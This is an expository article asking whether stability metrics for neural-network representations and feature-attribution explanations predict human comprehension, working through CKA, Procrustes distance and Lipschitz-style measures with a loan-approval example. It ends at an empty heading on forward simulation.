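# Do stability metrics for learned representations predict human comprehension?

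## Stability and comprehension as two different properties

In machine learning, a stability metric measures how little something a model produces changes when the conditions that produced it change slightly. The metric may be applied to the numbers inside the model, an explanation of one of its decisions, or the answer itself. The change in conditions may be a little noise in the input, a repeat of a procedure that draws random samples, or a new training run with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Comprehension is what a person can demonstrably do after seeing a model's output or an explanation of it, such as predict the model's next decision. Researchers often take a high stability score as a sign that people will understand a model. Most of these scores are computed without human participants, so whether they predict comprehension is an empirical question.

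### A classifier that decides loans

Suppose a bank trains a small neural network to approve or refuse loans based on an applicant's monthly income, debt, and years in their current job. The network converts these into, say, eight intermediate numbers, which are its representation of the applicant, and uses them to calculate a final score. One number might rise when debt is large relative to income, an idea familiar to any loan officer. Another might rise both for people new to their jobs and for people with middling incomes and no debt, a combination that has no name. A feature of the representation is a single unit, such as either of these numbers, or a fixed weighted mix of units, whether or not it matches a human concept.

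An explanation is a further object, usually produced by a separate method after the decision. Feature attribution, the kind that matters most here, gives each part of the input (each "feature") a weight for its influence on the output. A refused applicant might get −0.4 for debt, −0.3 for income and +0.1 for years in the job. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example, with a low income that "votes" against approval.

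Stability can concern any of these objects. The bank could retrain the network with a new seed and look for the unit that tracked debt against income. It could add ten euros to the applicant's income and see whether the attribution weights change. It could also run the attribution method twice on the same applicant, since some popular methods estimate their weights from random samples and may return different ones each time. Stability in one of these objects does not guarantee stability in another. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), minimal noise in the input visibly changed the explanations from most methods of the time, even where the underlying model was robust.

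### Five properties

Discussions of explanation quality run several properties together. The table separates five of them, using the refused applicant.

| Property | Definition | In the loan example | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | How little a representation, explanation or answer changes under a stated change of seed, input or sampling | The weight on debt stays near −0.4 when her income rises by ten euros | The model and a measure of similarity |
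| Self-consistency | Agreement of a model with itself across runs, inputs or samples, whether or not it is right or understood | Every run refuses her, with debt as the main reason | The model |
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model | Taking away her debt moves the score more than any other change | The model and the explanation |
| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful | A loan officer finds debt a sensible reason | People's judgements, or a stand-in for them |
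| Comprehension | What a person can demonstrably do after seeing an output or explanation | She correctly predicts that halving her debt would reverse the refusal | People taking a test |

A stability score measures self-consistency under one disturbance. Reports have to name that disturbance, because a classifier may keep its decision under noise but reverse it under a new random seed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen et al., 2022) uses "robustness" and "sensitivity" for the same property.

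Faithfulness is logically independent of both stability and comprehension. If an attribution method attributed every refusal to income when the network used only debt, its explanations would be perfectly repeatable but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate the criteria an interpretation should satisfy and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

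Stradiotti and colleagues class faithfulness and stability as "machine-side" metrics, which a program can estimate from the model and its explanations. Whether an explanation satisfies a user is a "human-side" matter and needs feedback from users. As a substitute for that feedback, they simulated plausibility for two medical datasets by checking each explanation against clinical guidelines, and other researchers have trained a model to imitate people's ratings. Both methods take human judgement from another source, and neither tests whether people understand the explanations.

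Plausibility and comprehension are the easiest pair to confuse, partly because of the words researchers choose. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (2025) measures "understandability" through its 117 participants' ratings of explanations on a five-point scale. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), "comprehension" means participants' own perception of how well they understood; the study measured objective understanding separately, by having them choose between models based on the explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) labels its measures more carefully, reporting gains of about 0.35 in *perceived* understanding and 0.26 in *perceived* trust. The ratings agreed well across seven scenarios, but that consistency does not make them a measure of actual comprehension. The difference matters in practice because an improvement in one outcome may not come with an improvement in another.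 *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which user studies often gave inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

### Comprehension of a model and comprehension of its output

Comprehension itself comes in two kinds, and a study can test one without touching the other.

Comprehending a model means knowing what it will do. A loan applicant comprehends the bank's model if she can predict whether the bank would lend to her with half the debt, or to her brother with the same debt and twice the salary. Comprehending an output means knowing what the text says and whether it is right. If the bank's letter gives an outstanding debt of 14,000 euros as the reason for refusal, she comprehends the letter when she can restate that reason and notice that she paid the debt off in March.

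Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) make a related distinction in *Beyond Accuracy* between a model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different outputs, and its error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. A loan officer may know that the network refuses everyone with less than a year in a job but not know which of those refusals are mistakes.

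The usual test of whether people comprehend a model is whether they can predict its behavior, but people can sometimes do this without fully grasping the model. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how it worked. After practice with feedback, each participant predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher and described the rule they thought it followed. Those whose description completely matched the real rule were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a description that matched weakly or not at all, often because their wrong rule happened to correlate with the right one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises the same concern about its own test, in which a participant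 might link the shape under a highlighted region with a class without grasping the rule behind it.

### Reasons to expect stability to help

People learn how a system behaves from repeated patterns, and erratic systems have few. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned participants 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, while declining it cost nothing. The true answers were random, so participants could profit only by learning when Marvin erred. When Marvin erred only on one describable kind of object, such as small circles, the share of participants making the best choice rose towards 100% over the rounds, though more randomness within that kind made the pattern harder to learn. In another version, Marvin also erred on 15% of all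 the other objects, and the share stayed close to 50%.

Each group had only 25 people before Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. They varied the randomness of a model's errors, so the result applies to explanations and representations only by analogy. Popowski and colleagues found something similar for a model's outputs. Their participants could predict a ranking by number of likes about 80% of the time or better, but only slightly more than 60% of the time after noise was added to the counts.

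For explanations, the argument for stability starts with contradictions between similar cases. Suppose two applicants differ by ten euros of income, and the explanation for one cites debt while the explanation for the other cites a short time in the job. A reader of both has no rule to apply to a third applicant. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) states that people expect the important factors for neighbouring cases to be similar. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) adds that contradictory explanations from one method would make people mistrust it. Chen and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that robustness raises trust. However, trust is different from comprehension, since people can trust what they do not understand.

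Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) point out in *ExSum* that people seldom care about a single explanation for its own sake and instead generalise from a handful to the whole model. In a classifier of film reviews, the word "memorable" received a weight of 0.48 in one sentence. A reader might conclude that more positive words receive at least that much weight, but this held for only 3.1% of them. To be right about 90% of these words, the rule had to allow any weight from −0.01 to 1, which made it nearly useless. Zhou and colleagues argue that explanations that vary slowly are easier to generalise from, whether or not they are correct. Their figures measure how well a written rule fits the explanations. They did not test readers, but the figures quantify the difficulty that irregular explanations create.

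A similar argument applies to training runs. Users learn how an AI system behaves over many interactions, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes, and an update can make what they learned wrong. If the bank retrains its network and the new run refuses different people, the loan officer's experience becomes less useful even if overall accuracy has improved. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one. In its user study, which used a combat game, participants who worked out the situations in which an AI failed could avoid them.

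Some reasons for wanting stability are unrelated to comprehension. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites justifiability and fairness: two nearly identical applicants should not receive very different advice on how to get a loan. This would still be a good reason even if neither applicant understood the advice.

### Reasons to doubt it

A stability score depends on the model, the explanation method and the chosen disturbance, but not on the reader. If an experienced loan officer and someone who has never heard of a debt ratio both read the refused applicant's explanation, the score is the same, but their comprehension may differ completely. The score alone therefore cannot determine how well a reader understands the explanation. Stability and comprehension could still be statistically linked, since a fixed group of readers might find the more stable of two explanations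 easier to understand. But that link would have to come from some fact about those readers, and the score includes no information about them because it only compares the model with itself.

An attribution method that gives every input a weight of zero is perfectly stable. Zhou and colleagues use it as an example of an explanation that is trivially understandable and completely wrong. An applicant who believed it would conclude that nothing she could change would matter. Popowski and colleagues tested ranking algorithms with human participants, including one that sorted posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation. This fixed rule gives the same ranking every time, yet participants did little better than guessing. Popowski and colleagues explain such failures by three conditions that an algorithm must meet together: its concept must come readily to mind, the concept must form a single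 coherent idea, and the algorithm must apply it as the person would. Participants' accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, with guessing at 50%. The study did not measure stability, but it is safe to infer from the comma rule's design that the rule is stable.

Stability can also work against a correct understanding. Suppose the bank used a decision tree instead of a network, a chain of yes-or-no questions whose first question is whether the applicant has been in the job for three years. Zhou and colleagues use this structure, with values of 2.99 and 3.01 on either side of the threshold. The two applicants go down different branches and may face entirely different criteria, so correct explanations for them should differ sharply. A method that smooths out this difference gets a better stability score, but it hides what the applicant at 2.99 most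 needs to know: that they fell just short of the threshold. Chen and colleagues call a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness inevitable in some situations. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes a partial fix that counts two inputs as similar only if the model's outputs for them are also similar. This excludes many pairs that straddle a threshold, but it would still penalise correct explanations when two branches reach nearly the same score for different reasons.

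Stability may be a poor predictor of an explanation's overall quality, even when quality is defined partly by stability. Stradiotti and colleagues labelled explanations as good only if they were stable, faithful and (by simulation) plausible, then tried to identify the bad ones. On a task of telling sleep from waking in brain recordings, a filter that used only stability scored 0.57 and one that used only plausibility scored 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

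### Necessary, sufficient or correlated

The claim that stability "matters" for comprehension could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

If stability is necessary, people cannot comprehend a model or an explanation without it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) come close to this claim in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, where they call robustness a crucial property for generating meaningful explanations. Experiments would support the claim if they lowered stability, held everything else fixed and found that comprehension failed for every group of readers. A single clear case of people comprehending something unstable would refute the strict version. The decision tree looks like such a case, since anyone who can see the tree can follow it on both sides of the threshold, but this is a thought experiment without test results.

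The comma rule is stable but not comprehensible, so stability alone is not sufficient for comprehension. Stability could still be sufficient in combination with other conditions, such as those of Popowski and colleagues. Testing this would require measuring those conditions alongside stability.

A correlation is a weaker claim, that across many models or explanations, the more stable ones are on average better understood. To show it, researchers have to measure both properties on the same items, use enough items, have people do a task, and rule out common causes such as simplicity, since a simple model may be both more stable and easier to follow. The available data can fall well short of this. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that the more consistently an explanation led different language models to the same answer, the higher users rated it for clarity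 and ease of following. But it relied on ratings rather than task performance, and it compared only four combinations of models. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

Suitable data are rare because few papers on explainability include human studies. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found 128 that reported a human study of any sort. Even a reliable correlation between stability and comprehension would only support prediction. A bank could use stability to guess which of two explanation methods its customers will understand better, but to conclude that making a method more stable will improve their understanding, it would need an experiment that changes stability and measures comprehension.

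## How stability is measured

Any such experiment needs a measure of stability, and researchers have many to choose from. Nofshin and colleagues, who ran an experiment on the stability of explanations, cite a survey that counted more than 23 formalisations of robustness. Terminology also varies, and papers on image models often use different terms for the same concept, according to *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023).

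Most of the formulas differ in two respects: what the researcher changes, and what they compare before and after the change.

| What changes | What the researcher compares | Usual metric | Score for perfect stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed, the training data or the model's width | Two representations of the same inputs | Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 1 |
| The seed, the training data or the model's width | Two representations of the same inputs | Procrustes distance | 0 |
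| The seed | Single features, matched across runs | Correlation or a similar score | 1 |
| The input, slightly | Two explanations from one model | Local Lipschitz ratio, maximum sensitivity, relative stability | 0 |
| The random samples that an explanation method draws | Repeated explanations of one decision | Spread of the weights | 0 |
| The random choices in a language model's output | Repeated answers to one question | Share of answers that agree | 1 |

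The last column needs watching. Several metrics with "stability" in their names measure instability, so a high score is bad.

### Centred kernel alignment

Retraining the bank's network with a new seed produces eight new intermediate numbers, and the third number in one run need not correspond to the third in the next. A wider network would not even have the same number of units. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that without a shared coordinate system there is nothing to correlate. Researchers usually compare relationships between inputs instead. If one run places two applicants close together and a third far away, they check whether the other run does the same.

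Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for this purpose. (Statisticians already knew its linear version as the RV coefficient.) The researcher feeds the same $n$ inputs to both networks and records the activations in two tables. Table $X$ has one row per input and $p_1$ columns, one for each unit of the first network. Table $Y$ has the same rows and $p_2$ columns for the second network. After subtracting each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero, the researcher calculates

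$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The symbol $\top$ swaps a table's rows and columns. Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ corresponds to a pair of units, one from each network, and is far from zero when they rise and fall together, or in opposition, across the inputs. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator therefore adds up the squared co-variation of every such pair, and the denominator rescales this sum to lie between 0 and 1.

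The numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. Each of these tables has one row and one column per input, and its entries record how similarly one network represents each pair of inputs. Linear CKA therefore compares two patterns of similarity among applicants, so it doesn't require matching units between the networks.

CKA therefore does not change when the units are reordered, the whole space is rotated or reflected, or all activations are multiplied by the same constant, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others. One reason to ignore such stretching, as the older canonical correlation analysis does, is that a network's next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a metric sensitive to it. They proved that a metric that ignores it cannot tell representations apart once a layer has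 as many units as there are inputs. They also observed that networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on which directions are large, so the stretching carries information.

In their experiments, CKA correctly matched the corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which the earlier metrics failed to do. This is good evidence that CKA detects what two runs of the same training recipe have in common. The experiments did not test whether a person could make sense of what the runs share.

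### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation. In the form that Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, gives,

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{R}\;\lVert X-YR\rVert_F^{2}\qquad\text{with } R^{\top}R=I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the condition on $R$ lets it rotate or flip the space but not stretch it. If the two networks have different widths, the analyst must first convert their representations to the same number of dimensions, and the definition does not specify how. When both tables have a Frobenius norm of 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2, which is the range given in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025).

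CKA and Procrustes distance are closely related. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the singular values of $Y^{\top}X$, which measure how strongly the representations share each direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that CKA depends on the sum of the $s_i^2$ and Procrustes distance on the sum of the $s_i$. A shared direction ten times as strong as another counts ten times as much in Procrustes distance but a hundred times as much in CKA. A CKA close to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error once scale is also adjusted, but at middling values the two metrics can diverge, with CKA giving more weight to the strongest shared directions.

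### A perfect score with the wrong labels

Suppose the bank's network had only two intermediate numbers, and consider four applicants. In the first run, axis 1 follows debt and axis 2 follows years in the job, both measured from the average. In the second run, the applicants form the same pattern, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Applicant | Run 1, axis 1 | Run 1, axis 2 | Run 2, axis 1 | Run 2, axis 2 |
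|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high debt, average time in job | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| B: low debt, average time in job | −2 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| C: average debt, long time in job | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| D: average debt, short time in job | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The four entries of $Y^{\top}X$ are 5.66, −1.41, 5.66 and 1.41, and their squares add up to 68. $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ each have a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{68}$. CKA is therefore 68/68 = 1. Procrustes distance is 0, because rotating the second run back by 45 degrees reproduces the first.

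Suppose a loan officer studied the first run and labelled axis 1 "debt" and axis 2 "years in the job". If she kept those labels for the second run, she would wrongly conclude that A, whose time in the job is average, had served the longest of the four, and that D had above-average debt. A plain correlation between each axis and the same-numbered axis in the other run detects the problem. It is 0.89 for axis 1 and only 0.45 for axis 2.

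She can no longer read the representation correctly, but she may still be able to predict the bank's decisions, since the next layer can compensate for the rotation and approve exactly the same people. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) describes CKA as a comparison that does not require a coordinate in one model to mean the same as a coordinate in another. This is an advantage when asking whether two models organise scientific papers alike, but it means CKA cannot tell someone who has learned what each coordinate means whether those meanings still hold.

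An exact rotation is an artificial case, but the same underlying problem is common. Sankaran describes it in networks that learn features from images, where feature $l$ of one run need not be related to feature $l$ of the next because each pattern is spread over many units. He found that the subspace, the full set of directions the features cover together, is often stable from run to run if there is enough training data. He therefore measures two kinds of stability. For subspace stability, he aligns the runs by Procrustes analysis and measures their average distance from a common mean. For selection stability, he calculates the share of runs in which a statistical procedure picks each aligned feature as useful for predicting an outcome.

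Sankaran also thinks people can often interpret the subspace when they cannot interpret its individual features. If he is right, the appropriate metric depends on what people are shown. CKA or Procrustes distance would suit a map of all the applicants, where the orientation hardly matters. A list of named features needs a metric that matches features one by one, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders.

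### How far to trust CKA

CKA can collapse when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with a copy of itself in which they had moved some of the points a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of the unmoved points}\rVert^{2}}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^{2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

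where $\rho$ is the share of points left in place (at most half), $x$ runs over all the points, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions that the data occupy. Because CKA subtracts the mean, moving one point away from all the others is equivalent to moving all the others away from it, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs and one stray point, the first factor is about 0.0001, and Davari and colleagues expect the other factors to be too modest to compensate.

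They checked this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They moved part of the data in its last hidden layer in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. The same simple classifier could still sort both the original and the altered data with more than 90% accuracy, but the CKA between them fell to nearly 0. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when the image was moved a long way.

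Noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding strong, task-irrelevant random activity to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is around 0.1.

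CKA can also be high when representations differ, and this error is more worrying for anyone who treats a high score as a good sign. Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of three networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels and one not trained at all. CKA was high between them, although their filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful. They also retrained a network to reach CKA values they chose while preserving its outputs, and even produced charts of layer similarity in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before the manipulation, 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all layers and 85.4% when they lowered it.

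Davari and colleagues accept that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. Their warning applies most to models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pre-trained models downloaded from the internet. It is less of a concern when one laboratory trains two models the same way. They still advise using several metrics together.

A more mundane source of false similarity is a shortage of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two tables of unrelated random numbers, which simplifies to

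$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_2+n+1}}$$

With 1,000 inputs and 10 units in each table, this gives 0.01, as it should for unrelated data. It gives 0.80 with 4,000 units in each table and 0.99 with 100,000. Murphy and colleagues found the same inflation when they compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains. Shuffling the brain data, so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, hardly changed the ordinary CKA score.

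A corrected version, usually called debiased CKA, fell to zero on shuffled and random data. It found a small real similarity on one of the two kinds of brain recording and none on the other. Kornblith and colleagues had already offered this correction in an updated version of their paper, but published papers kept reporting uncorrected scores. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* uses debiased CKA but cautions that some statistical bias remains. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and finds that the sampling error varies widely across settings. A CKA of 0.9 between two seeds therefore means little without the number of inputs, the number of units and the version of the formula.

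### Whether the metrics agree

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested agreement on speech. Their outside standard was a two-dimensional map of vowels, which phoneticians can draw from the resonances of the vocal tract without using a neural network. They scored 27 representations of speech in 15 languages by how well each reproduced this map, using CKA, Procrustes distance and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between categories in one representation with those in another.

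The three metrics ranked all 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. But the 27 included controls, such as untrained networks and a model that had only seen images, which any sensible metric ranks near the bottom. Without them, the correlations among the remaining 16 fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and in English alone one pair of metrics had a correlation of only 0.64. Two models trained the same way from different random seeds are likely to be more similar than any of these models are to each other, so the metrics could agree even less when comparing seeds.

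A stability score depends on the inputs chosen for testing, and this choice turned out to matter more than the choice of metric. Khaous and Wisniewski found that pre-trained speech models had an advantage of about 0.05 on their scale over simple spectral features. When two analysts each drew five vowel categories at random, their estimates of this advantage differed by 0.15 on average. Agreement between the rankings of the 16 representations from two such draws was only 0.31, but rose to 0.84 with 14 categories. Few papers would report the choice of inputs as part of the metric.

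Their check on the vowel map is also relevant to stability scores in general. They calculated the map separately from two halves of the recordings, and the two results agreed almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997. But they warned that "reliability is not validity", because if the software consistently mislabeled one resonance as another an octave away, both halves would contain the same error and agree just as well.

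### The local Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity

For explanations, the usual procedure changes the input and keeps the model fixed. Let $x$ be the applicant's data as a list of numbers, and let $e(x)$ be the list of weights that an attribution method assigns to them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's metric from 2018 compares $x$ with slightly altered versions $x'$ from its neighbourhood $N(x)$:

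$$L(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

The plain norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is straight-line distance. The ratio is the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, at the worst neighbour. Mathematicians call a bound on such a ratio a Lipschitz constant, hence the name. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents the measure with the extra condition that the model must predict the same class for $x$ and $x'$.

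Suppose the weights on debt and income move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) while the input moves by 0.1. Each weight changes by 0.1, so the distance between the old and new weights is $\sqrt{0.01+0.01}\approx 0.141$. Dividing this by the input's change of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 1.41.

This figure depends on the units. If the 0.1 is in thousands of euros of monthly income, the same change in euros is 100, and the ratio becomes 0.0014. Agarwal and colleagues report that the ratio should ideally be close to 1. But that target is meaningful only when inputs and weights are on comparable scales, and an explanation that varied less would normally count as more stable. Researchers cannot try every neighbour, so they usually sample some, and the true maximum may be higher than the one they report.

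Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, drops the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert e(x')-e(x)\rVert$$

The researcher chooses the radius $r$ and looks for the largest change in the explanation within it. If $r$ is 0.1 and no neighbour produces a larger change than the one in the example, the score is 0.141. The two metrics treat sudden jumps differently. If the weights had changed by the same amount after an input change of only 0.01, maximum sensitivity would still be 0.141, but the Lipschitz ratio would be 14.1.

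Both metrics give a perfect score of 0 to any explanation that never changes, whether or not it is useful. A bank could send every applicant a leaflet stating that debt counts for 0.6 and income for 0.4. If its model added up debt and income with those weights, the leaflet would be correct for everyone and probably useful. If the model were a neural network that refused some people over debt and others over their time in the job, an applicant would learn nothing about her own case from the same leaflet.

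### Allowing for changes in the model

The leaflet fails because its explanation does not change when the model treats people differently. The Lipschitz ratio can heavily penalise an explanation that does change, as in the decision tree with its threshold at three years in the job. If only income counts below the threshold and only debt above it, the correct weights on income and debt are (1, 0) for the applicant at 2.99 years and (0, 1) for the one at 3.01. The weights differ by 1.41 and the applicants by 0.02, so the correct explanation has a Lipschitz ratio of about 71. A method that reported (0.5, 0.5) for both would have a ratio of 0 but be wrong about both. Restricting the comparison to neighbours with the same prediction does not help if the bank refuses both applicants.

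Agarwal and colleagues object to the Lipschitz ratio on these grounds. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points and made slight changes to one input. The network put all the altered versions in the original class, but its internal representations of some of them were far from that of the original and close to those of points in the other class. They argue that an accurate explanation should differ for those altered versions.

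Their solution is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in something the model does. They propose three versions and take the maximum over neighbours with the same prediction. Relative input stability (RIS) still uses the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert,\;\varepsilon\right)}$$

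The inner fractions divide entry by entry, which turns absolute changes into proportional ones. This allows comparison between attribution methods whose weights have very different sizes. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces the input with the model's internal representation $\mathcal{L}(x)$:

$$\mathrm{RRS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert\dfrac{\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}(x')}{\mathcal{L}(x)}\right\rVert,\;\varepsilon\right)}$$

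Relative output stability (ROS) is for cases where the researcher cannot see inside the model. It uses the raw scores $h(x)$ from which the model picks its class, and takes their absolute change:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert,\;\varepsilon\right)}$$

In the running example, the weights change proportionally by 0.1/0.6 and 0.1/0.4, which gives a numerator of about 0.30. With one neighbour and invented values for the model, the metrics differ greatly for this change.

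| Metric | What moves | Size of that change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIS | One input goes from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| RRS | One of two hidden units goes from 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ROS | The raw score goes from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The explanation looks unstable relative to the input but steady relative to the representation, since the representation also changed a good deal. When two applicants get almost the same score for different reasons, ROS would divide by a number close to zero and make the explanation look extremely unstable, but RRS would account for the change in the hidden units.

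Relative stability allows an explanation to change along with the model, but it does not penalise one that fails to change. The leaflet never changes, so its numerator is zero in all three formulas and it still gets a perfect score. Measuring changes proportionally can also let trivial ones dominate the score. A weight that moves from 0.001 to 0.011 has grown by 1,000%, though no reader would care about the difference.

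Agarwal and colleagues applied the three metrics to seven attribution methods, including a control that assigns importance at random. They used data on credit applicants, defendants released on bail and people's incomes, with 100 cases from each dataset and 50 slightly altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on RRS and ROS, beating the others by 12.7% on average. This is unsurprising because the noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs largely overlap, so the averaged gradients will be similar even where the model changes abruptly.

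In the third kind of disturbance, the explanation varies while the input and the model stay the same. Stradiotti and colleagues define stability as the degree to which a method can give different, possibly conflicting, explanations for one prediction. They used KernelSHAP, an attribution method that relies on random sampling, with 100 samples per explanation. Drawing more samples would make the weights more repeatable without changing the model. They classified the least stable 10% of explanations in each dataset as unstable, a cut-off that depends on the other explanations and is unrelated to what a reader would notice.

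The distance between two lists of weights has no such connection either. Suppose the weights on debt and income go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) while the input moves by 0.1. The Lipschitz ratio is only 0.28, but the main reason given in a refusal letter would change from debt to income. If the weights go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3) over the same input change, the ratio is ten times as high, at 2.8, but the main reason is still debt.

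## How comprehension is tested, with a study of 200 people as the example

If a bank's refusal letter now cites income instead of debt, only a test with readers can show whether they notice the change or whether it makes them worse at predicting the bank's decisions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, by who takes part and how closely the task resembles real work.

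In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task. For example, the bank would give explanations to its loan officers and count how many mistaken refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another person writes the explanations. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that people without special training can do it. For example, online volunteers might predict the network's decisions about invented applicants. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of people. CKA, the Lipschitz ratio and the other stability metrics are all of this kind.

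Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formulas were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or the property in question, or when a method was still immature or an experiment would be unethical. By that standard, researchers can use stability as a stand-in for comprehension only after someone has shown that the two are correlated.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects the arguments for evaluating explanations without people. Results from different user studies are rarely comparable. People prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method can score badly in a user study for accurately describing a network that works in an unexpected way. Changing a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could assess. These are good reasons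 to measure faithfulness without people, but weak reasons to measure comprehension that way, because comprehension is by definition something people do.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced methods for explaining models, published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those involved domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers. A third of all the papers relied entirely on individual examples that looked convincing. The share of papers with calculated metrics rose slightly over that period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

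Suh and colleagues later found a much lower share, with 128 human studies making up only 0.7% of their total. But the two figures are not comparable. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and examined only the 253 papers that matched, so they would have missed any study that the abstract did not mention. Their total also included every paper with the right keywords, whether or not it proposed a method. They point out that even if their search had undercounted human studies by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%.

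The quality of these studies is another problem. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part, and that many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

### Forward simulation

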